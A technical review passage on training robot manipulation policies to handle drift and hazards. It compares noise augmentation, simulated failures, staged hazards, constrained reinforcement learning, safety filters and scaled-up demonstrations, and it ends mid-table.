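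The tests covered six kinds of policy on 51 simulated manipulation tasks from the RLBench collection, with 100 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task. The average success rate rose from 54.2% to 63.4%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary noise augmentation. Each kind of policy gained between 7 and 12 percentage points.

These gains may be too optimistic, since Park and Lee report the best-performing PARS setting for each task. If they used the same 50 runs to choose the setting and to score it, picking the best of three equally good settings would add about 6 percentage points by luck on a task with a success rate near 50%. Their test of recovery provides better evidence. They started policies from states that had already drifted, and with PARS, the planned motion ended closer to the demonstrated positions than it began for four of the six kinds of policy. For the other two, it still moved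 away, but less than without PARS.

The robots in these tests received exact positions instead of camera images. Camera images would have shown the arm in its old place while the joint readings gave a different position. PARS also never executes the shifted motion during training, so nothing checks whether the freely chosen first half of that motion would pass through a wine glass.

### How far small noise reaches

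To estimate how much of this data would come from near a hazard, suppose the gripper's path passes 50 millimetres from the glass. Suppose also that normally distributed noise spreads the gripper's position around that path with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. The glass is then ten standard deviations from the path. The table gives the chances for a single step taken beside the glass.

| Standard deviation | Within 20 mm of the glass | Touching the glass |
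|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1 step in a billion | 1 step in $10^{23}$ |
| 10 mm | 1 step in 740 | 1 step in 3.5 million |
| 20 mm | 1 step in 15 | 1 step in 160 |

With 5 millimetres of noise, even a dataset as large as DROID would almost certainly contain no example within 20 millimetres of the glass. The noise makes the density ratio finite, because every distance now has some probability. But if a policy reaches the glass in 1 of every 100 steps, the ratio is about $10^{21}$, which in practice is no better than an infinite ratio.

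The noise that Zhang and colleagues use has a maximum size, so it can push the gripper only a limited distance from the path. If the noise never exceeds 2 millimetres per step and the operator removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, the gripper can't get more than 20 millimetres from the path.

Small noise teaches the policy to return to the path from nearby, but not what to do at the glass. Defenders of adding noise, like defenders of corrections, can reply that a policy that always turns back early doesn't need that training. This is a fair reply for drift, as long as nothing pushes the robot further from the path than the noise did.

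More noise brings the gripper closer to the glass, and 10 millimetres of noise looks like a good compromise in the table. At that level, a thousand demonstrations with 10 steps each beside the glass would include about 14 steps within 20 millimetres of it, with very little risk of contact. Raising the noise to 20 millimetres would produce hundreds of close approaches, but up to 6% of the demonstrations would hit the glass. An alert operator would steer away harder as the gripper got close, which would make both contacts and useful examples rarer.

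As a policy improves, calibrating the noise to its errors keeps the training data closer to the demonstrated path. In Wang and Kantor's flat world, the best noise level was 8 to 16 typical steps of motion in the first round but only 2 to 4 by the fourth, because the policy had improved. Noise in the arm's motion also can't create hazards caused by other people, such as someone reaching across the table.

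### Collisions on paper

If noise rarely leads to a hazard, engineers can put the hazard into the data directly. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, is an early example. It used about 60 days of continuous expert driving with no real collisions. A policy cloned from these recordings got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

The policy saw the world as a map from above, with other vehicles as boxes, so it was easy to redraw a scene with the car somewhere else. They shifted the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original path. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or through other vehicles. They kept these and added a loss for collisions:

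$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\mathrm{Obj}(x,y)$$

$B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car will cover the point $(x,y)$ on a map of $W$ by $H$ points. $\mathrm{Obj}(x,y)$ is 1 where there is another object and 0 elsewhere. Unlike the behaviour cloning loss, this loss penalises an error toward a parked car more than an equal error away from it.

They compared versions of the policy in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre on a bend, the purely cloned version never recovered, while every version trained on altered paths recovered at least half the time. But versions trained on altered paths still hit a parked car in about half the runs, even with the collision loss added. The collision rate fell to 10% only when training also ignored the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, so that the penalties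 could outweigh it.

The 10% figure represents two collisions in 20 runs, and some of the variations left too little time to avoid a collision. Still, the difference is large, and it shows that returning to the lane and avoiding collisions are separate skills. The policy learned to return to the lane from examples, but it needed an explicit signal that collisions are bad before it learned to avoid them.

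### Failures made in a simulator

A simulator can play the same role for a robot arm with cameras, where the scene can't simply be redrawn on a map. *FailSafe* uses a planner that completes a task by moving the arm through a series of poses. The software shifts or rotates one pose, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the run only if the task then fails. It next looks for an action that would move the arm from a point on the failed path to one on the correct path. Finally, it replays the run with this correction and discards the example unless the task succeeds.

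This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections from three tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. A separate vision-language model trained on these pairs checks on the robot every 10 steps and can take over briefly to correct it. With this model's help, the average success rates of three VLAs rose from 14.7% to 37.3%, from 78.7% to 82.7% and from 90.7% to 98.7%. It also helped the third VLA handle a sphere and a charger that were not in the failure data, raising its success rate from 53.3% to 70.7%.

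The replay is an advantage over data collected by hand, because it proves that each recorded correction works at least once. But it only tests whether the task succeeds, so a correction that knocks over an unrelated object on the way to the cube would pass. The corrections also begin before the failure has fully developed, so the arm mostly learns to get back on course rather than to deal with the consequences of failure.

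Zhao and colleagues treat these two problems separately in FLARE. When the arm is only out of place, they insert a disturbance and a connecting motion into existing demonstrations so that the policy learns to try again. In their experiments, they expanded 10 human demonstrations to 500 and displaced the arm by up to half a metre and 45 degrees. Half a metre is a hundred times the 5 millimetres in the noise example, so scripted displacements aren't limited to such small deviations.

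When an object such as a mug has fallen or moved, returning the arm to its earlier position doesn't restore the scene. For these cases, a multimodal language model examines videos of the robot at work and identifies states from which the policy can't continue. Engineers then collect a small library of "Reset" skills that restore the scene, and another model determines when to use them while the robot works. Unlike the displacements, this method requires observing the robot's failures first.

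### Staging a hazard by hand

A person can also stage a hazard without a simulator by laying a mug on its side and positioning the gripper above it, then demonstrate how to stand the mug up again. Repeating this twenty times with the mug at different angles gives twenty examples of a state that thousands of clean demonstrations may not contain. Because each recording starts with the mug already on its side, plain behavior cloning can use all of it without learning to drop mugs.

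Hu and colleagues end episodes after an intervention because the policy might never reach the later states by itself. This concern applies even more strongly to hazards that a person stages from scratch. When a robot drops a mug, the mug may still be rolling while the gripper is half closed and the arm is moving, but in a staged scene the mug is still and the gripper is open. A policy trained on the staged scene may do badly after a real drop, and time spent staging states that never occur is wasted.

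For drift and failed grasps, this is a good reason to run the policy first. The videos in FLARE show a sensible compromise, which is to let the robot fail where failure does little harm, note the states it gets into, and then stage those states.

The objection is weaker when the hazard is a person reaching for a glass, because a staged reach has to resemble human behavior rather than the policy's. The position and speed of the robot's arm during the reach still depend on the policy, but engineers can vary both in the recordings.

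Staging is also the only acceptable way to record some events. To record the policy's own behaviour with a hand 5 millimetres from a moving arm, somebody would have to put a hand there and let an untested policy continue. With a foam hand, a plastic glass and a slow arm, an operator can demonstrate stopping and backing away at any distance, including contact. But the substitutes differ from what they replace. A foam hand doesn't flinch, and a plastic glass weighs less than a real one. A policy that responded to the presence of a cage may also learn to stop only for foam.

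## The case for training on failures or guarding the policy with a safety filter

Apart from the collision penalty in ChauffeurNet, every remedy so far needs a person or program to supply a good action for each dangerous state. Two other approaches don't rely on imitation for safety. In the first, the policy learns from the consequences of its actions, including harmful ones. The second leaves the policy unchanged and adds a safety filter, a separate component that changes any action that would break a safety constraint.

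### What a cost signal adds

Unlike the behaviour cloning loss, a cost signal distinguishes errors toward the wine glass from errors away from it. Suppose contact with the glass has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. If 30 of every 100 runs that pass through a state end in contact, that state's expected future cost is 0.3. An action that leads to a state with an expected cost of 0.05 is then better than one that leads to a state with an expected cost of 0.6, even though nobody has demonstrated either action and the robot has not yet touched the glass.

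A value function predicts total costs or rewards. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, and training makes actions with better results more likely.

### Bounding the expected cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a mobile robot to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. The robot earns a reward $r_t$ for the task and pays a separate cost $c_t$ of 1 for each safety violation. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit $b$:

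$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Engineers choose how much harm to allow by setting the limit $b$ on expected cost. To meet this limit, training multiplies the total cost by a penalty $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the reward. Training raises $\lambda$ while the expected cost is above $b$ and lowers it when the cost is below $b$, which lets it find the penalty that meets the limit.

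The simulator used 150,000 generated homes, with hazards such as narrow corners, crowded fragile objects, a knife balanced on an edge, and a hot stove. The table compares SafeVLA with two versions of an earlier policy, one tuned by reinforcement learning for task success alone and the other with a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

| Task | Task success only | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
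|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

The total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than for the policy tuned for success alone, and success was slightly higher. The *SafeVLA* project page also reports that in extreme scenarios where the robot fails, the average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the policy tuned for success alone. These figures measure harm directly, but only in simulation.

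An average of 8 violations per run on the hardest task is still a lot, and the constraint itself permits some harm. If the limit is 0.01 broken glasses per run, a robot that takes 17 seconds per run could break 17 glasses in an eight-hour shift of about 1,700 runs without exceeding the limit.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) raises this objection to penalties on expected cost and proposes estimating the states from which the robot can still stay safe. Training optimizes the policy for the task inside that region and only for recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

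A collision usually produces a cost signal only at the moment of contact, so the value function has to learn from many collisions which earlier states led to them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to provide earlier warnings in simulated driving by having a pretrained vision-language model score the scene. The rate of catastrophic outcomes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but they found no evidence that the scores anticipated collisions.

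### Learning from good and bad attempts

Reinforcement learning also works on real robots, where failed runs are expensive and their data shouldn't be wasted. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues) describes RECAP, which Physical Intelligence used to train a VLA on demonstrations, the robot's own runs and human corrections.

A person labels each run as a success or a failure. Every step costs one point, and a failed run ends with a large additional penalty. From all the runs, a value function $V$ learns to predict the points still to come, so in a run that is going well, its output is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of the actions from step $t$ to step $t+N$ is

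$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts 200 remaining steps, and after 50 steps it predicts 120. The advantage is $-50-120+200=30$, because the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it instead drops the shirt it was folding and the prediction rises to 260 remaining steps, the advantage is $-110$.

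RECAP then adds a short text label to the policy's input, marking the advantage as positive or negative relative to a threshold for the task. The policy trains by ordinary imitation on all the labeled data, good and bad. When the robot performs a task, the input always carries the positive label. Unlike plain cloning, this lets the policy learn from a run with a dropped shirt without learning to drop shirts. Human corrections always get the positive label, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally.

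In tests, robots trained with RECAP folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, tasks that take 5 to 15 minutes. Compared with the same model tuned on curated demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour on the two hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, shirts lay in a position that often caused the earlier policy to fold them with the collar in the wrong place. Two rounds of RECAP, each with 600 runs and no human corrections, brought the success rate to 97%.

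These impressive results measure success and speed. Annotators counted damage to a box as a failure, but the researchers report no rates of collisions, spills or near misses. The reward may encourage risk. A detour around a wine glass that takes 10 extra steps lowers the reward by 10 points, while knocking the glass over lowers it only if that delays the task or the annotator marks the run as failed. Engineers could add a penalty for breakage, but a person or system would have to detect it.

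*Failing Forward* trains a second action generator on the policy's failed runs and, while the robot is operating, steers the policy away from actions that generator would produce. In 50 trials with a real arm picking up a cube, this steering raised the same trained model's success rate from 50% to 92%, though this too measures only task success.

### Where the failures happen

A policy that learns from consequences has to experience them, which is a problem when the consequence is hitting someone's hand. Rare hazards are also likely to be missing from its training data. In box assembly, a RECAP round of 960 runs has about a 9% chance of including an event that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

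Simulation can supply many of these failures, as it did all of SafeVLA's violations. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow from a given sequence of actions. The training data is 1,500 simulated runs per group of tasks, half of them with collisions. A second network predicts the probability of contact at each step. The policy then practises inside the predicted video, with a penalty on predicted contact that rises or falls as in SafeVLA. For the real robot, the researchers added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The resulting policy had the best average rate of collision-free success across five real tasks, so a policy can benefit from collisions that no real robot has had.

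The reply is strongest for contact between rigid objects, whose shapes engineers can measure. A wet mug slipping through the fingers, or a person who pulls back and then reaches in again, is probably much harder to simulate well. A world model also predicts each stretch of video from its own earlier predictions, so its errors can accumulate over a run, much as a cloned policy's can.

*CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) addresses a different hazard, two robot arms hitting each other or the objects they hold. A network learns to predict these collisions, first from 200,000 simulated examples and then from 350 real runs. When the predicted risk exceeds 0.85, the system blocks the action and moves the arms apart until the risk falls to 0.30. The training also steers the policy toward lower-risk actions.

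Across five real tasks and six policies, with 30 trials per combination, the share of runs with such a collision fell from 54% to 23%, and the success rate rose from 45% to 61%. Unlike RECAP's results, these measure harm on a real robot. For one policy, blocking alone reduced collisions from 62% to 42%, and the full system reduced them to 25%. In one run, the system blocked two arms from coming together to remove a pen cap, although the task required it.

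Nearly one run in four still ended in a collision, because a learned predictor can miss a danger. A filter based on explicit geometry offers a stronger guarantee, as long as the geometry is right.

### A margin and how fast it may shrink

*VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, and adds a filter that enforces an explicit constraint while the robot works. The usual tool is a control barrier function, which starts with a margin $h(x)$, where $x$ is the robot's physical state. The margin is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For an obstacle, $h$ can be the robot's distance from it minus a required clearance.

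Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the condition that every action $a$ has to satisfy:

$$\dot h(x,a) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all at the boundary. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

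When the policy proposes an action $a$, the filter executes the closest action that meets the condition:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\; \tfrac12\|\tilde a - a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,\tilde a) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

If the proposed action already meets it, nothing changes.

Suppose an arm moves straight toward a wall and must stay at least 20 millimetres away. Its safety margin is $h = d - 20$, where $d$ is its distance from the wall in millimetres. If the arm approaches at speed $v$, the margin shrinks at that speed, so $\dot h = -v$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, where the factor 2 is per second, the condition becomes $v \le 2h$. The table shows what happens when the policy keeps commanding 100 millimetres per second.

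| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Highest allowed speed | Executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm/s | 100 mm/s |
| 70 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm/s | 100 mm/s |
| 45 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm/s | 50 mm/s |
| 30 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm/s | 20 mm/s |
| 20 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm/s | 0 mm/s |

From 70 millimetres on, the margin follows $h(t) = 50e^{-2t}$. It is about 7 millimetres after one second and about 1 millimetre after two, but it never reaches zero.

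If the obstacle is a hand approaching the arm at 300 millimetres per second instead of a wall, the condition becomes $v \le 2h - 300$. With a margin of 50 millimetres, $v$ can be at most $-200$, so the arm must back away at 200 millimetres per second or faster. The filter needs the hand's speed to calculate this limit.

The example also assumes that the arm changes speed instantly and that the filter knows the distance exactly. If the camera places the wall 25 millimetres too far away, the arm can hit it even though the calculated margin stays positive. These filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which *SafeDojo* describes as impractical in open-ended settings. A margin based on distance also doesn't prevent a mug from slipping out of the gripper, because each hazard needs its own $h$ and an action that can keep that $h$ positive.

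### How the filter creates covariate shift

Even a filter that works perfectly can make the task fail. If a glass stands between the gripper and the tray, a cloned policy may keep commanding a straight line. The filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the glass, so the arm stops in front of it or slides off to one side, and the demonstrations may include neither situation. The filter's correction changes later states just as a policy error would, and it can be far larger than the half-millimetre errors considered earlier.

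Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured how a safety filter affects a policy's success on three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. The policy succeeded in 70% of runs on average without a filter, but in only 4% with a control barrier function. On a real task, where the robot sorted blocks while a person picked up others, the policy's success rate with the barrier function was 43%, and the robot often ended up in places from which the policy could not recover.

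One response is to build the constraints into how the policy generates actions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English and colleagues (2026) found that this outperformed methods that correct single steps, especially on long tasks. Huang and colleagues keep the filter but change the demonstrations.

### Varied demonstrations behind a filter

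Their method, InteR-VLA, gives the filter responsibility for avoiding collisions. The demonstrations only have to teach the policy to finish the task from wherever the filter pushes the robot. To test this, they used a Franka arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every test run, an obstacle blocked the direct path. They fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. The first 50 were the same for every version, and the other 150 were of one of three kinds:

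- *Standard* demonstrations took the direct path, with obstacles nearby but not in the way.
- *Diverse* demonstrations had no blocking obstacles, but the operator varied the path, for example by curving it or shifting it left or right.
- *Avoidance* demonstrations had an obstacle in the way, and the operator went over it or around either side.

The filter located the obstacle with a camera that also measures depth, and modeled both the obstacle and the gripper as ellipsoids. The table shows the share of 20 runs that finished the task without a collision.

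| Task and model | Standard, no filter | Standard + filter | Diverse + filter | Avoidance + filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The headline increase in safe success, from 0% to as much as 90%, compares the last column with the first, so it combines the effects of the filter and the avoidance data. Without a filter, the standard policies hit the obstacle in every run, although they finished the task in 30% to 70% of runs. Comparing only versions that have the filter is a fairer test of the demonstrations. In that comparison, avoidance data raised safe success on the drawer task from 5% to 90% for one model and from 40% to 90% for the other.

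This is still a large effect. With 20 runs, the uncertainty range is about 70% to 97% for the 90% figure and about 22% to 61% for the 40% figure. The advantage of avoidance over diverse demonstrations is less certain, because the difference across all four rows, 66 safe successes in 80 runs against 57, could be chance. The filter prevented collisions in all 240 runs that used it, so the true collision rate with these obstacles is probably below about 1.2%.

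Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations improves coverage if the new demonstrations resemble the filtered robot's states more closely than the standard ones do. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

The additional experiments mostly support it:

- With obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, kinds or positions, both new kinds of data beat standard data by at least 20 percentage points when all had the filter.
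- With 50 added sponge demonstrations instead of 150, the π0.5 policies trained on the new kinds of data still reached 50% and 60% safe success, compared with 5% for standard data.
- At a fixed number of demonstrations, safe success on the sponge task rose with the number of ways the operator went around the obstacle.
- In a mix of 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 standard ones of the drawer task, π0.5 reached 65% on the drawer, compared with 5% for standard data alone.
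- In two harder layouts, one with two obstacles and one with an unfamiliar gooseneck object, both kinds of data gave at least 55%, and standard data gave 0% and 5%.

The test without a filter is the most informative about safety. On the sponge task, π0.5 policies trained on diverse data avoided collisions in 80% of runs, and those trained on avoidance data in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. The diverse demonstrations contained no blocking obstacles, so the policy trained on them had no examples of avoiding one. It probably avoided many obstacles because its paths happened to curve around them. Even demonstrations made to show avoidance didn't make the policy safe without a filter.

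The obstacles in all these tests stood still, and no person reached into the workspace. The results therefore support using the method to avoid stationary objects, such as a glass, but it hasn't been tested on a moving hand.

### Braking without leaving the path

Römer and colleagues avoid the shift by changing only how fast the arm moves. Their filter turns each action chunk into a smooth path and checks it up to 1,000 times a second. Before the arm moves on, the filter plans a short stretch of the path followed by a stop, and calculates everywhere a nearby person could move in that time. If the arm could reach the person while moving too fast, the filter rejects the plan and carries out the last stop that passed the check, so the arm always has a verified way to stop.

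The filter also addresses the delay caused by action chunks, because it can brake in the middle of a chunk, long before the policy takes its next observation. The policy receives camera images and joint positions but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble the training data when the filter slows the arm.

In 120 real runs of sorting blocks, taking blocks from a person's hand and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face, the filtered robot succeeded in 80% of runs and never broke a safety constraint. Without the filter, it succeeded in 79% but broke a constraint in every run. The robot breaks a constraint whenever its arm moves too fast for a contact that could occur, given how quickly people can move, even if it hits nobody. The filter's safety guarantee holds only if the assumed limits on human speed and sensor error are correct.

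*PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies a similar idea to cars, with a filter that can change the acceleration but not the steering. Such a filter cannot guide a robot around an obstacle. An arm that brakes for a hand can continue when the hand moves away, but it will wait indefinitely in front of a wine glass. Braking is therefore the better choice for people passing through. For objects that stay put, the robot needs a filter that permits detours and a policy trained on enough different paths to finish the task from where the detour leaves it.

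## What happens when demonstrations of the same kind are added

The extra work of corrections, staged hazards and safety filters would be hard to justify if recording more ordinary demonstrations achieved the same thing. In several experiments from 2026, researchers tested whether it does by keeping the task and recording procedure the same, training policies on datasets of different sizes, and counting successes.

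### A gripper that lifts nothing

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of these tests, using a real two-armed robot. The robot had to put a named object into a named container, with five other objects and two other containers on the table. They fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations, with three training runs at each size, and tested every policy on the same 50 layouts, none of which appeared in training.

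They also ran a separate 50-trial probe in which a script made the gripper close on nothing. A policy failed if the arm lifted anyway. The table compares ordinary demonstrations with a version that Liu and colleagues altered.

| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary | Empty lifts, ordinary | Success, altered | Empty lifts, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 86% | 48% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 84% | 66% | 34% |
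| 500 | 42% | 82% | 84% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 80% | 96% | 18% |

Each doubling of the ordinary demonstrations raised the success rate by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for each doubling with the altered data. With the ordinary data, the rate of empty lifts fell by only 2 points per doubling, and the whole fall from 86% to 80% could be due to chance.

The alterations had three parts. An image-editing model added distracting objects to the wrist camera's pictures, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action stayed correct. A vision-language model wrote more detailed descriptions of each movement. Training also included segments from 400 short recordings of random motion and deliberately failed attempts, each labelled with what the arm actually did. For example, a segment from a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might be labelled as moving an empty gripper to the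 left and opening it.

The altered version with 125 demonstrations matched the success rate reached with 1,000 ordinary ones. This eightfold difference overstates how much human work was saved, because people also had to record the 400 extra clips. It is better to compare equal amounts of extra recording. With 500 demonstrations, adding only the random and failed segments reduced empty lifts from 82% to 44%, while adding successful demonstrations of the same total duration reduced them only to 80%.

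When the gripper held an object, the policy trained on all three alterations lifted in 92% of trials, compared with 94% after ordinary fine-tuning, so it had not simply become less likely to lift in general.

### A decision that never varies

Liu and colleagues explain the empty lifts with a short argument from information theory. Let $d$ be the decision after the gripper closes, either to lift or to open again, and let $e$ be the visual evidence of whether the gripper holds anything. The mutual information $I(d;e)$ measures how much the evidence reduces the uncertainty about the decision. It can't exceed that uncertainty, which is the entropy $H(d)$:

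$$I(d;e) \le H(d) = -\sum_d p(d)\log_2 p(d)$$

If the operator lifts after closing the gripper in every demonstration, the entropy of the decision, $H(d)$, is zero. The picture of the gripper then contains no information about the decision, and a policy that ignores the picture fits the data perfectly. Entropy depends on the share of demonstrations with each decision, so it is zero whether there are 125 such demonstrations or 1,000.

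The argument holds strictly only if the decision never varies. If operators reopen the gripper in 1% of demonstrations, the entropy of that decision is about 0.08 bits, and collecting ten times as much data doesn't change it. But the larger dataset contains ten times as many examples of reopening, as in the earlier $np$ calculation, and a network may learn from 100 examples what it could not learn from 10.

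A milder version of the problem arises when a decision does vary but two cues for it always agree. For example, as the operator reaches for the named object, that object also fills the wrist camera's view. A policy can fit the data either by following the instruction or by heading for whatever looks large, and more demonstrations in which the two cues agree don't favour either rule. After ordinary fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, a distracting object near the wrist camera drew the robot away in 68% of trials. Doubling the demonstrations reduced this only to 66%, while the altered data reduced it to 20%.

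Liu and colleagues note that their failure segments don't demonstrate recovery, because the recordings show what happens around an empty gripper but never how to complete the task from there. The probe shows that the arm often refrains from lifting, but not that it opens the gripper and tries again. Teaching it to do that requires recordings of second attempts.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, found similar evidence by accident. The demonstrations began with an idle stretch, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy, a widely used diffusion model for robot actions, learned to stay still. It failed to start in 106 of 110 test runs, and it did about as badly with 200 demonstrations as with 12. Cutting the idle opening from the same recordings reduced the failures to start to 15 in 150 runs. However, two other kinds of policy trained on the uncut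 recordings started every time, so a flaw present in all the data doesn't affect every policy equally.

### Peg insertion with up to 300 demonstrations

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, fine-tuned π0.5 for two real Franka arms. In one task, the robot picks up a socket with its left arm and a peg with its right, then joins them while holding both. The researchers tested policies trained on 50, 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and each failed all 30 of its trials. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so the result excludes a large improvement but not a small one.

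In the other task, the arms pass two bowls from one to the other and stack them in a draining basket. Success rose from 20% with 100 demonstrations to 26.7% with 150 and 30% with 300. These rates are 6, 8 and 9 successes out of 30 trials each, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

Every demonstration contains an insertion, so a decision that never varies can't explain the failure at peg insertion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that human demonstrations may be inconsistent where the task requires the most precision. If so, more recordings would contain the same inconsistency. This is plausible, but they did not measure how consistent the operators were.

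Adding 200 demonstrations to the original 100 left peg insertion at zero success, while adding 50 runs with human takeovers raised success to 63% on both tasks, so the robot was capable of peg insertion. These results agree with the *DreamVLA* experiment on a simulated humanoid and with RaC's comparison against full demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues' own method used the same number of extra runs and succeeded in all 30 trials of each task. It first trains small policies by reinforcement learning for the difficult moments, then uses them to label the states that the main policy reaches.

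In the same work, training on 50 runs in which those small policies had helped, instead of 10, raised success from 90% to 100% on the peg and from 73% to 90% on the bowls. More data of one kind can therefore help a lot when its actions are good enough. But training on 10 of these runs plus 10 that the main policy performed by itself, with labels from the small policies, already gave 100% on both tasks.

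### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, doubled the number of real demonstrations from 50 to 100 for each of three tasks, in which a Franka arm placed a block on a coaster, swept a cube into a dustpan or inserted a plug. They tested each policy under familiar conditions and then with a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side, and objects in random positions. Each figure combines 90 runs, 30 per task.

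| Model and conditions | 50 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, familiar | 67.8% | 78.9% | 11.1 points |
| π0.5, unfamiliar | 52.2% | 54.4% | 2.2 points |
| π0, familiar | 64.4% | 76.7% | 12.2 points |
| π0, unfamiliar | 50.0% | 54.4% | 4.4 points |

The gain of 2.2 points is the difference between 47 and 49 successes in 90 runs. An approximate 95% confidence interval for it is

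$$0.022 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.522 \times 0.478}{90} + \frac{0.544 \times 0.456}{90}} = 0.022 \pm 0.146$$

The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 17. The researchers would have needed about 8,000 runs with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.2 points.

With the two models combined, the average gain under familiar conditions is 11.7 points, with a range of about 2 to 21, so the extra demonstrations probably helped. Under unfamiliar conditions, the average gain is 3.3 points, with a range of −7 to 14. These results suggest that more demonstrations help most under the conditions in which people recorded them, but the 8.4-point difference between the two gains is smaller than its uncertainty of about 14 points either way.

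Chen and colleagues propose keeping the 50 real demonstrations and letting the policy practise in a simulated copy of the scene. The simulator identifies the stage at which each run failed, and training then discourages the actions from that stage. Their π0.5 policy succeeded in 72.2% of runs under unfamiliar conditions, 17.8 points more than a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations. The range for that lead is about 4 to 32 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The method also used 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, but these don't explain the lead, because a policy trained on them and the 50 real ones without practice succeeded in only 41.1% of runs.

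### From 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories

Researchers can add far more data in a simulator. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) generated up to 100,000 successful demonstrations with an automatic expert that was given the exact position of every object. The policy was given camera images and the name of one of five objects, such as an apple or a mug, and had to grasp that object.

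When the objects could lie anywhere on the table, ten times as much data changed the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 2% to 1%, and that of π0.5 from 4% to 6%. With 100 trials per figure, neither change can be distinguished from chance. π0.5's gripper ended up close to the correct object in 16% of trials, up from 11%, and grasped some object in 15%, up from 13%. All three measures rose for π0.5, which fits the idea that a larger model keeps learning slowly from additional data.

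The gains were larger when each object stayed within its own region of the table. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 demonstrations raised the success rate from 41% to 48% for SmolVLA and from 10% to 18% for π0.5. SmolVLA also gained 5 percentage points in an easier setting when the number of demonstrations grew from 500 to 1,000.

Another test suggests that the policies in these easier settings learned where each object usually lies instead of how to find it. Emukpere and colleagues trained SmolVLA with each object in three of five regions, then tested it with the objects in the other two. Every object and every region appeared in training, but not in those combinations. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials on the familiar combinations and in none on the new ones.

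### Where ordinary demonstrations clearly helped

The strongest evidence for more demonstrations comes from Cowling, who used a cheap arm to put a green ball into a basket while ignoring two red ones. With more demonstrations, ACT, a policy with no earlier training on robot data, went from almost never succeeding to succeeding in more than 90% of runs. The table gives the successes out of 40 runs and the number of training passes through the data.

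| Demonstrations | ACT, successes | ACT, passes through the data | π0.5, successes | π0.5, passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 130 | 16 | 31 |
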